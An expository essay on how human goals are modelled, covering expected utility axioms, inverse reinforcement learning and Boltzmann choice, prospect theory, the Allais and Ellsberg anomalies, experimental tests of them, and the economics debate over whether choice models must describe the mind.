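# Modelling human goals: formal theory and the empirical study of how people decide

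## What is a model of human goals, and how do theory and data enter it?

A model of human goals is a formal description of what a person wants, most often a function that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person wants more. Economists build such models to forecast demand and to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. Psychologists use them to explain behaviour, and engineers use them to give machines objectives that have proved too hard to write by hand. Nobody can observe a goal directly, so modellers infer what people want from what they do and say, which requires a theory of how wants lead to actions. Most modellers base that theory partly on axioms of rational choice and partly on experiments on how people think and choose, though some use only one of these sources.

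### Predicting choices and inferring goals

Research on human goals involves two tasks that look alike, predicting what people will choose and inferring what they want, whatever they actually do. A developer who wonders which features will sell a fitness-tracking app has only the first task. *Preferences as fairness judgments*, a review of methods for eliciting preferences, uses this example and compares the developer's value function to a formula for the path of a falling leaf. The function describes a regularity that helps forecast choices, but it doesn't show what is good for the buyers.

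Sometimes, though, a forecast depends on knowing what people want. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so no record exists of how Danes behave under a low one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues used car owners' choices under the high tax to estimate what they want, then computed what people with those wants would do under other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol makes most citizens better off, raises total revenue from cars and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. A summary of past behaviour could not have supported the claim that most citizens would be better off, because that depends on what they want.

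It also helps to distinguish three kinds of statement. "Nobody should pay to end up where they started" is a claim about how people ought to choose, and defending it takes an argument. "Most people turn this bet down" is a claim about how people do choose, which we can check against observations. "She would rather be safe than rich" is a claim about what somebody wants. This third kind is the hardest to support because it requires both observations of her and a view about how well her choices serve her goals.

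### Expected utility and its axioms

On the theory side the usual starting point is expected utility theory. Call a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities a lottery. If a lottery L gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, and u is the person's utility function, the expected utility of L is

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

and according to the theory a person should pick the lottery for which this sum is highest. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the formula its foundation in 1944 by starting from preferences alone and asking what they must be like for such numbers to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their answer as four axioms.

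Completeness requires that a person can compare any two options, either preferring one or ranking them equally. Transitivity requires that if a person ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, they also rank C at least as high as A. The standard defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who starts with A and prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, ending up with the same option and less money.

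Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. This is plausible even when the worst outcome is death and the best is a gain of ten dollars, since people who cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill accept a minute chance of death for a small gain. Independence, the last axiom, requires people to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common when comparing them. If B is at least as good as A, then a 30 percent chance of B with C otherwise must be at least as good as a 30 percent chance of A with C otherwise, for any C.

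Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order. That function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale, so it can't be used to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. The proof also shows how to measure a person's utility on this scale from their answers to questions about lotteries. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning 120 dollars has a utility of 1, researchers can ask what chance of winning 120 dollars the person would find exactly as good as 50 dollars for sure. If the answer is two in three, the utility of 50 dollars for this person is 2/3. For someone whose utility rises in proportion to money, it would be 50/120, or about 0.42.

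Many people defend the axioms as rules for how people should choose. Whether people actually follow them is an empirical question, and experiments have found that people systematically violate them. Prospect theory, a descriptive theory of how people evaluate gains and losses, was designed to capture these violations.

### Choices as evidence of wants

Most economists have drawn their evidence from choices. Revealed preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson, defines a person's preferences by the choices they make. Completeness then follows almost automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because a person who must choose always chooses something. Most philosophers instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. If preferences are defined strictly by choices, "he chose what he did not want" is a contradiction, yet it is an ordinary thing to say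 of someone who has misread a contract.

According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, a paper on the idea of "true preference", economists before the 1980s generally agreed that people's preferences were complete, consistent, independent of irrelevant context and revealed in choice, and that a person's welfare could be measured by how well those preferences were satisfied. If all of that holds, predicting choices and inferring goals are nearly the same task. Behavioural research then found systematic inconsistencies in real choices, along with systematic effects of context.

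Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions, from normative preferences, the person's actual interests. They name five conditions that make a gap between the two more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices that trade the present against the future. An employee who has never opened the company pension form meets at least three of these conditions, so her staying out of the plan is weak evidence that she wants no pension.

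### Behaviour over time

Expected utility in the form above deals with one choice, while a taxi driver crossing a city makes hundreds, each of which changes what is possible next. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formal description. At each moment the driver is in a state (this junction, this traffic) and takes an action (turn left). A reward function R gives every such step a number, and the driver's goal is the total over the journey, with later steps discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

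R(step 0) + γ·R(step 1) + γ²·R(step 2) + …

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every action in each state. The policy represents a person's behaviour, and the reward function represents their goals.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and learns a policy that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to use IRL to pass skills on to machines and to find out what natural systems are optimising. Skalse and Abate point out that these two uses set different standards. A reward function that has little to do with a driver's motives may be good enough for teaching a machine to drive by imitation, provided the machine drives well,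 but it would fail if the purpose were to learn what the driver wants.

Either way, IRL needs a decision model, an account of how goals and circumstances produce behaviour, including any errors. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which is often unrealistic because people make mistakes and have limited information. But a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour is out of reach, since in Skalse and Abate's view it would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most IRL methods instead assume that a person does the best thing, with some noise.

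### The Boltzmann rule

The commonest way to add the noise is Boltzmann rationality. If option a has value V(a) to the person, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) ÷ [the sum of exp(β·V(b)) over every available option b]

β measures how sensitive the person's choices are to value. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1, which is why *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) treats β as a measure of how good an optimiser the person is. For behaviour over time, V(a) is the immediate reward of action a plus the highest total reward obtainable afterwards.

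Suppose a person chooses between 50 dollars for sure and an even chance of 120 dollars or nothing. If utility is linear in dollars, the options are worth their expected values, 50 and 60 dollars. With β at 0.1 per dollar, β times the 10-dollar gap is 1, so the probability of taking the gamble is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹), about 73 percent. With a gap of 50 dollars it would be above 99 percent. Under this rule, people often choose the worse option when the gap is small but rarely when it is large.

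Theorists have derived the rule in more than one way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a paper on reward learning, derives it by requiring that a person's choices be good enough on average and assuming as little as possible beyond that. Decades earlier, economists had derived it by assuming that the person always takes the best option, but that the observer can't see everything that makes it best, such as a passing mood or a taste for betting on Fridays. If these hidden tastes follow one particular bell-like distribution, the choices the observer sees have exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. Rawat and Rust trace this approach to Daniel McFadden in 1973 for single choices and to Rust in 1987 for sequences.

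The two pictures fit data on a single choice equally well, but they imply different things about the person's goals. Our gambler passes up the bet 27 percent of the time. An economist would say the gambler wanted the sure 50 on those occasions, while Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method, the first in IRL to use the rule, treats those choices as errors.

### Running the example backwards

Suppose we have only behaviour to go on, and a person who faces this choice a hundred times takes the gamble 27 times. The formula then implies that β times the gap in value is about −1, and the data determine only this product. If β is 0.1, the gamble is worth about 10 dollars less to this person than the sure 50, or about 40 dollars. But the choices alone don't explain why it is worth 40 dollars, and they give no reason to suppose that β is 0.1.

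Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, uses a family of utility functions in which the utility of x dollars is x raised to a power α. When α is below 1, each additional dollar adds less utility, which makes a person averse to risk. Given α, we can compute a gamble's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount the person would find exactly as good as the gamble, and use it as the gamble's value in the Boltzmann rule.

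| The person | Worth of the gamble | β per dollar | Takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, knows the odds | 60 dollars | 0.1 | 73% |
| Dislikes risk (α = 0.63), knows the odds | 40 dollars | 0.1 | 27% |
| Linear utility, believes the chance of winning is one in three | 40 dollars | 0.1 | 27% |
| Dislikes risk more (α = 0.5), knows the odds, chooses more carelessly | 30 dollars | 0.05 | 27% |

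More choices of the same kind would not distinguish the explanations, because three quite different people produce the same choice frequencies. Carelessness alone cannot explain why someone takes the sure money more than half the time in the long run, because with linear utility and correct odds, lowering β to zero reduces the gamble's share only to one half. It can explain a short streak, since someone choosing at random has a one-in-sixteen chance of taking the sure money four times in a row. As the table shows, carelessness and a dislike of risk can also explain the choices together.

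Both accounts predict the next such choice equally well, but an adviser who chooses on the person's behalf needs to know which is true. Someone who misjudges the odds would want the gamble on learning the real chance, while someone who dislikes risk would still want the 50 dollars. Misjudged odds are an example of systematic bias, which, unlike random error, leads away from the best choice in a predictable direction. An adviser who assumes linear utility, correct odds and Boltzmann noise cannot represent either person. That adviser's decision model is misspecified, meaning that it differs from how the person actually decides. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), a paper on an alternative to the Boltzmann rule, states that if a decision model cannot explain behaviour even when the reward is known, nobody can use it to recover the right reward from behaviour alone.

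Different data do help, because one can learn β by offering people a choice between options whose values are not in doubt, such as a guaranteed 50 dollars and a guaranteed 40 dollars. At β = 0.1 the rule predicts that people will take the 50 dollars 73 percent of the time, and at 0.05 only 62 percent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers the training of AI systems on people's judgements, states more generally that β cannot be identified without some reward function known in advance to calibrate it. In practice, hardly anyone would ever choose 40 dollars over 50. Using one β for easy and hard choices alike is a simplification, and some researchers let it vary with the question and the person.

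### What counts as theory and what counts as data

The calibrating offer is a small choice experiment, in which a researcher sets the options and records what people pick. The choices may be hypothetical or involve real money. *Scaling up health interventions in resource-poor countries* gives the example of asking people to choose between two ways of delivering antenatal care, a choice for which there may be no market data. Process data, such as spoken reasoning, eye movements or response times, are evidence about how a person reached a choice. A participant who says "I never win these things" gives a hint about what they believe the odds are, which a record of their choices alone would not contain. Field records come from ordinary life and can be very large. Rawat and Rust report an IRL study that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and an earlier one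 on Pittsburgh taxi drivers that correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes held back for testing.

Formal theory consists of what the modeller writes down before consulting the data: the axioms, their consequences, the shape of the utility function and the rule for errors. Almost every working model uses both theory and data. In Liang's example, theory limits the candidate utility functions to power functions, and the modeller then estimates α from data on how people value lotteries. This restriction gives α a clear meaning but excludes in advance anyone who misperceives probabilities. A neural network trained on the same lotteries excludes far less and depends much more on the data, though someone still has to choose which facts about each lottery it receives. The Google Maps model has 360 million parameters and still relies on an assumption about how travellers turn preferences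 into routes.

How much theory a model needs depends on what the data cannot determine. Choices alone are generally not enough to separate what people want from what they believe, so modellers often assume one to learn the other. Economists commonly assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, then infer what people want from their choices. Anderson and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Rawat and Rust cite, did the reverse with professional tennis players. They assumed that a server wants to win the game, made some further assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, and used the direction of the serves to infer what each player believed about the chances of winning.

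## What did experiments find that the axioms of rational choice had missed?

Many people make combinations of choices that the axioms of expected utility theory rule out. The best-known cases break the independence axiom. The French economist Maurice Allais, working from intuition, published the first of them in 1953. Later experiments measured how common such choices are and revealed other patterns that nobody had found by thinking about the axioms.

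### The Allais problem

Allais posed two hypothetical choices with payoffs in francs. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) reports a dollar version that psychologists used later. In the first choice, a person can take 1 million dollars for certain or a lottery with an 89 percent chance of 1 million, a 10 percent chance of 5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In the second, the person chooses between an 11 percent chance of 1 million and a 10 percent chance of 5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first and the chance of 5 million in the second.

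Write u(1) for the utility of a million dollars, and so on. Someone who takes the certain million must have

u(1) > 0.89·u(1) + 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0)

and subtracting 0.89·u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

Someone who takes the chance of 5 million in the second choice must have

0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0)

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) leaves

0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1).

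The two results contradict each other whatever numbers u assigns, so no degree of risk aversion can explain both answers. Writing the lotteries as a hundred numbered tickets shows what the choices have in common.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: certain million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| First choice: lottery | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
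| Second choice: 11% chance of 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Second choice: 10% chance of 5 million | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

The two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options. The statistician Leonard Savage had based his theory of rational choice on the sure-thing principle, under which people should disregard events that have the same outcome whichever option they take. *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes the common answers as the usual example of a violation of this principle. Savage gave those answers himself when he first met the problem, then studied a table like this one and decided that his second answer had been a mistake.

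Allais thought that a reasonable person could stand by both answers. Such a person may want something the payoffs leave out, such as not having to know that they gave up a certain million. If a modeller treats "nothing, after refusing a certain million" as a separate outcome, the contradiction disappears. But if modellers can redescribe outcomes freely, they can make the theory fit almost any choice, and it then predicts very little.

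### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg raised a similar problem for beliefs in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet that a ball drawn from it is red than that it is black, which suggests that they think red more likely. Yet most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Yellow wins either way, so this second choice implies that they think black more likely than red.

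People seem to prefer known odds to unknown ones. In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, they would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No single set of probabilities fits these preferences, so economists who assume a goal and infer beliefs from choices cannot infer one for people who choose this way.

### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a series of such problems in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Their respondents, mostly students and university staff, answered hypothetical questions about sums in Israeli pounds. In a group of 95, 80 percent preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky then divided both chances by four, and 65 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Under expected utility theory, this divides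 the difference in expected utility between the options by four, so it can't change which one a person prefers. Economists call the reversal the common ratio effect.

Another pair of problems showed that people evaluate changes rather than final sums. Seventy respondents imagined receiving 1,000 and then choosing between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000, and 84 percent took the certain 500. A second group of 68 imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69 percent gambled. In final sums, both groups had the same choice, between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

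Prospect theory therefore measures each outcome x as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually what the person has or expects to have. The value of a lottery is

V = π(p₁)·v(x₁) + π(p₂)·v(x₂) + … + π(pₙ)·v(xₙ)

where v gives the value of a gain or loss and π turns each probability into a decision weight. Kahneman and Tversky described v and π in 1979 only by their general shapes. A common choice for v, which they adopted in 1992, is

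v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ·(−x)^α for losses.

Loss aversion means that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, so λ is above 1. Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at about 2.25 in 1992. If value is proportional to the amount won or lost (α = 1) and probabilities are not distorted, an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 is worth 75 − 112.5 = −37.5, so the person turns it down.

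For the weights, Liang gives a formula from 1987:

π(p) = δ·p^γ ÷ [δ·p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

When γ is below 1, small probabilities receive too much weight and large ones too little, so a change from 1 to 10 percent matters more than a change from 41 to 50 percent. Mullainathan and Rambachan take values for δ and γ from earlier large experiments, including the pair δ = 0.926 and γ = 0.377. With these values and α = 1, we can evaluate both choices the 95 respondents faced.

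| Option | Decision weight | Expected value | Prospect theory value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.610 | 3,200 | 2,439 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.380 | 750 | 1,139 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.354 | 800 | 1,418 |

The model predicts a choice of the certain 3,000 and then of the 20 percent chance of 4,000, as most respondents chose. Going from certainty to 80 percent lowers the weight by nearly two fifths, while going from 25 to 20 percent lowers it very little.

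These findings have held up well in replication. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated the original questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The results replicated for 94 percent of the items, although some effects were weaker than in 1979. Participants in both studies chose between imaginary sums of money.

Fewer people give contradictory answers to the Allais problem when real money is at stake. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, which used hypothetical payoffs, 61 percent of 72 respondents gave the contradictory pair of answers. Mullainathan and Rambachan cite a meta-analysis by Blavatskyy and colleagues in which only 16 percent did so when the payoffs were real. Experiments with real payoffs don't offer millions, so the smaller sums may account for part of that difference.

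Even where the pattern is well established, it is unclear what the weights represent. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) offered people riskless payments that were split into parts to look like lotteries. People's valuations showed the same apparent probability weighting, often just as strongly, and those who showed it most in the riskless tasks also tended to show it in real lotteries. If that result holds up, much of the curve in π comes from the difficulty of working out what an option is worth. The curve would still help to predict choices, but an adviser would be wrong to treat it as part of what the person wants.

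### Learning the odds from experience

In all these problems, the experimenter states the odds. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026), in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*, point out that prospect theory tacitly assumes that people read, understand and believe such descriptions of the odds. Outside the laboratory, people often have no description and learn from experience instead, as a driver learns how risky a junction is by driving through it.

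In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students to choose between lotteries. Half of them read descriptions of the lotteries. The others saw two buttons on a screen, each of which produced a random outcome from one lottery, and pressed them as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. When the options were 3 points for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4 points, 36 percent of those who read the description chose the gamble, compared with 88 percent of those who had sampled. When the gamble was instead a 10 percent chance of 32 points, 48 percent of those who read the description chose it, compared with 20 percent of those who had sampled.

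In both problems, the samplers chose as if the rarer outcome hardly mattered. That outcome was a one-in-five chance of getting nothing in one problem and a one-in-ten chance of 32 points in the other. People who read descriptions of the odds tend to give rare events too much weight. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

Small samples explain much of the gap. The typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times in all, or seven or eight times per button, and someone who draws seven times from a lottery with a 10 percent chance of a prize has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the prize. In a later meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people (Wulff and colleagues, 2018), reliance on small samples was the largest cause of the gap, but a gap remained in cases with almost no sampling error.

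This would have been hard to derive from the axioms, because expected utility theory does not include how a person learned the odds. The theory allows people with different information to choose differently, so a student who never saw the 32 points violates no axiom by ignoring them. But it gives no reason to expect people to stop after 15 draws, or to treat the same odds differently once they know them.

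### Preference or noise?

The case for experiments is weaker for the two oldest anomalies, which Allais and Ellsberg found by asking themselves how they would choose. Researchers confirmed both afterwards. A theorist who understands an axiom well can search for situations in which following it feels wrong, but will not learn how many people share the feeling or whether someone who breaks the axiom would do so again.

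The second uncertainty matters a good deal because random error can imitate the common ratio effect. Suppose a woman follows expected utility theory but chooses with Boltzmann noise, and she takes 3,000 for certain 80 percent of the time when the alternative is an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so her choices become more erratic and she takes the 25 percent chance of 3,000 only 59 percent of the time. If her errors are independent, she will show the common ratio effect in 33 percent of paired trials and the opposite reversal in 12 percent. An experimenter who compared those rates would conclude that she violates the independence axiom, although she used the same utility function for every choice.

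McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking for valuations. For example, a participant states what certain sum would be as good as an 80 percent chance of 4,000, and then what sum would make a 25 percent chance of winning it as good as a 20 percent chance of 4,000. Under expected utility theory the two sums should be the same, so the average answers should also be the same if the errors average out. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they found no systematic preference of the kind the common ratio effect suggests. The same participants also made paired choices, which McGranaghan and colleagues used to show how noise could produce the effect in people without the preference.

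Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations are also biased. If people misjudge utility, the resulting errors in their money valuations can be larger in one direction than the other, since a dollar adds more utility at some levels than at others. The misjudgment also has a larger effect on the second valuation, in which the sum is won only a quarter of the time. They prove that under such assumptions a very wide range of average valuations is compatible with expected utility theory. They also object to the noise model, because noise doesn't produce a common ratio effect if a person's utility function fluctuates from moment to moment but always has the expected utility form.

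Their alternative is to check whether the majority comes to prefer a different option. The woman in the example becomes less consistent when the probabilities shrink, but she still chooses the 25 percent chance of 3,000 more than half the time. Noise can bring her choices closer to an even split without taking them past it. In Kahneman and Tversky's data, by contrast, the share choosing 3,000 fell from 80 to 35 percent.

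The test is less reliable for groups. Suppose that 70 percent of a group resemble this woman and the other 30 percent strongly prefer the 4,000 gamble at both sets of odds. The share choosing 3,000 then falls from 56 percent at one set of odds to about 41 percent at the other, even though everybody follows expected utility theory with noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that noise can explain a wide range of choice frequencies if it is unrestricted enough, but they argue that a test allowing for all such noise would have little power to detect real violations.

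Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied their test to 143 studies from an earlier survey. A common ratio effect appeared in 41 percent of the studies and the reverse effect in 7 percent, an imbalance hard to attribute to chance. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, each effect appeared in 10 percent. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the difference to the choice of problems, since earlier experimenters had mostly used a narrow range of payoffs and probabilities and the effect weakens outside it. Prospect theory doesn't predict a reversal of preference for every set of payoffs and probabilities.

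On this evidence, the effect is real for problems like Kahneman and Tversky's, but it isn't a general rule about how people choose. Researchers are still studying the effect, and the AEA RCT Registry lists a further experiment, *Expanding Common-Ratio and Common-Consequence Comparisons* (2026).

### A search for anomalies by algorithm

Experimenters tested a narrow range of problems partly because people had to think of them. Mullainathan and Rambachan replaced the theorist's intuition with a neural network trained on a large public dataset. In it, 14,711 online workers made more than a million choices between lotteries. They used 9,831 of the dataset's problems, set aside 1,000 for testing, and trained the network on the rest to predict what share of people would choose each option. On the test problems, the network predicted these shares considerably better than expected utility theory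 did.

They then set up a contest between two computations. One, which they call the falsifier, proposes a small set of choice problems, and the network supplies the predicted choices. The other represents the theory and looks for the utility function that fits those predictions best. The falsifier keeps adjusting payoffs and probabilities to make even the best fit as bad as possible:

maximise over choice problems [ minimise over utility functions ( average error ) ]

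The search first looks for a single problem that the theory can't fit, and tries larger sets only if it finds none. It therefore returns a minimal contradiction, like the Allais pair, in which some utility function allows each answer alone but none allows both. A second procedure starts from one problem and alters it in small steps that change the network's prediction but not the predictions of expected utility theory.

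Mullainathan and Rambachan first tested both procedures on simulated people who followed a version of prospect theory. The procedures produced 309 anomalies, which the two economists sorted by hand into families. One family includes the common ratio effect as a special case, and two others were, as far as the economists knew, new to the literature.

In one of the new anomalies, a simulated person first chooses 7.17 dollars for certain over a lottery that pays 8.98 dollars with a 78 percent chance and 6.71 otherwise. In a second choice, the person switches to the lottery, even though it has worsened and the alternative has improved. The lottery's chance of paying 8.98 dollars has fallen to 51 percent, while the alternative now pays 8.04 dollars with a 55 percent chance and 7.17 otherwise.

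This happens because the weighting formula gives a certain outcome a weight of 1, but with the values used here (δ = 0.726 and γ = 0.309) it gives the two uncertain outcomes weights that add up to only about 0.84. The simulated person therefore values the improved alternative at about 6.41 dollars, less than the certain 7.17 dollars it replaced, and the worsened lottery at about 6.61 dollars.

When applied to the network trained on real choices, the procedures found the same families of anomalies. Of 881 anomalies involving lotteries with two payoffs, 36 belonged to the family that contains the common ratio effect and 92 to the two new families. In the other 753, the network predicted that most people would choose a plainly worse option, one with no better chance of reaching any given sum and a lower chance of reaching some. Such choices occurred in 14 percent of the problems in the dataset,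 and they may reflect inattention more than any attitude to risk.

Mullainathan and Rambachan next tested 60 of the anomalies, half of them with three-payoff lotteries, on 1,047 new participants who could win real money. For two-payoff lotteries, 11.4 percent of response pairs violated expected utility theory in the family that includes the common ratio effect, and 8.5 percent did in the family of the 7.17-dollar example. For three-payoff lotteries, 7.2 percent did. These rates are near the lower end of the range of about 8 to 16 percent that paid experiments have found for the classic anomalies.

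The rate was statistically above zero for 48 of the 60 anomalies, but occasional mistakes would also push it above zero. Mullainathan and Rambachan therefore calculated how often people would have to pick the wrong option by mistake for expected utility theory to be consistent with the results. For the typical anomaly, the required error rate was between 4.5 and 13.7 percent of choices, depending on the family of anomalies, which is not implausible for people answering thirty questions online. For several individual anomalies it was close to 20 percent, which makes them better candidates for real departures from the theory.

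## Must an economic model of choice describe the mind?

Kahneman and Tversky took the answers to their problems as evidence of how people think. Many economists accept the same answers but draw no conclusion about thinking. For them, a utility function summarises a person's choices, and whether it resembles anything in the person's head is a question for another discipline. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this position behaviourism. Its rival, mentalism, treats preferences and beliefs as real states of mind, which we can't observe directly but can study through their effects, as physicists study electrons.

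The dispute matters for modelling goals because, if a preference is only a pattern of choices, a model that predicts every choice fully describes what the person wants.

### Judging a theory by its predictions

Samuelson's version of revealed preference began in 1938 with a rule about shopping. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she should not buy B on another day when she can afford A. An economist can check this against receipts and prices without asking what the shopper was thinking. If her purchases also pass a stronger test that rules out longer cycles, she behaves as if she were maximising a utility function, whether or not she calculates anything.

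Critics had long complained that economics was unrealistic and rested on an outmoded psychology. Milton Friedman gave the general defence in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), arguing that we should judge a theory by its predictions, whether or not its assumptions are realistic. His best-known example, reprinted in the online magazine Evonomics, is an expert billiard player who makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could solve them almost instantly. Nobody thinks he does this, but Friedman trusted the hypothesis because a player who couldn't somehow reach much the same result wouldn't be an expert. He argued similarly that a firm that strays far from maximum profit is unlikely to stay in business, whatever its managers believe they are doing.

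Both examples come with a reason to expect nearly optimal behaviour. The player has practised for years, and competition removes failing firms. Neither reason applies to an employee who chooses a pension plan once in her life, so the as-if assumption needs separate support in her case. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, cite a related criticism by Starmer, who examined how Friedman and Savage had defended expected utility theory. He found that both men relied on an unstated account of mental processes to justify leaving mental processes out of the theory.

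### The case for mindless economics

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argued explicitly for this attitude in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They were answering researchers in neuroeconomics, who hoped to rebuild the theory of choice on studies of the brain.

Gul and Pesendorfer begin with what economics studies. Economists explain choices, use records of choices as data, and define their terms by reference to choices. A neuroscientist may trace risk aversion to fear responses in the amygdala, a small region of the brain. An economist calls a person risk-averse if each extra dollar adds less to her utility than the last. *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of slides presenting Gul and Pesendorfer's argument, says that which statement is more true depends on the discipline.

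The two economists conclude from this that evidence about the brain cannot refute an economic model, because the model contains no claims about the brain. Econlib (2006) accepted the principle, since a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but complained that they came close to defining economics in a way that cuts it off from other subjects.

Gul and Pesendorfer also argue that economists can forget the non-choice evidence that suggested a new theory of choice once they have worked out what the theory implies about choices. They reason that the theory either predicts choices that the old one did not, in which case economists can test it against observed choices, or predicts no new choices, in which case the change is empty. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes the passage in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015).

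Their view of welfare has the same structure. Standard economics defines a person as better off when she gets what she would choose. No discovery about happiness can disprove a definition, although somebody could propose a different one. They call using brain science to overrule people's choices "a form of social activism".

Economists can still take ideas from psychology. The slides give the example of David Kreps's 1979 work on the wish to keep one's options open. Someone who may win a lottery would like to be able to buy an expensive car later, but would not want to be committed to buying it. She therefore prefers the menu "car or no car" to either option alone, whereas in the textbook model a menu is worth only as much as its best item. Kreps expressed this wish as two rules about choices between menus. Adding options never makes a menu worse, and options that add nothing to a small menu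 also add nothing to a larger menu that contains it. He proved that people who follow both rules choose as if they were unsure of their own future tastes. An economist can test the rules without asking people how uncertain they feel.

### Evidence other than choices

The dilemma assumes that choices can settle every question about choices, and Noahpinion gives a case from finance where they may not. Returns on shares are slightly predictable over long periods. Some economists think this happens because investors' aversion to risk rises and falls, others because investors' expectations are not rational. In the standard formula the price of an asset is

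p = E[m·x]

where m depends on how much investors value money in each possible future and x on what they expect the asset to pay. Prices reveal only the combination of the two, just as choices between gambles reveal only the product of β and a difference in value. Surveys of investors' expectations might separate them. If the answers also helped to forecast prices, a trader could make money from evidence that Gul and Pesendorfer consider irrelevant. In a comment on the post, Barkley Rosser says that surveys of the currency market from the late 1980s did point one way. In those data, changes in the reward that investors demanded for bearing risk were far too small to explain the swings in exchange rates.

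Gul and Pesendorfer could count survey answers as a kind of behaviour, but then little would remain of their rule against non-choice evidence. *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* similarly complains that Gul and Pesendorfer exclude some facts about how people process information and admit others without a principle for telling them apart.

The economist Colin Camerer gave the most detailed reply in *The case for mindful economics*. He observes that about a dozen theories can explain the usual answers to Ellsberg's problem. Economists could work out what each theory implies for things like share prices and contracts, then test them all, but that would take a great deal of labour. Camerer proposes giving more credit to theories that also fit what we know about the brain.

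He also answers the claim that choices are the only way to measure a quantity such as risk aversion. In a study by Hsu and colleagues, including Camerer, volunteers chose between a certain payoff and a bet while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The odds of the bet were known in some trials and unknown in others. Volunteers who minded unknown odds less showed less activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. By extending that relationship to people with no activity there, the researchers predicted a value of 0.85 for the parameter that measures aversion to unknown odds. When they later estimated the parameter from the choices of patients with damage to that region, they got 0.82.

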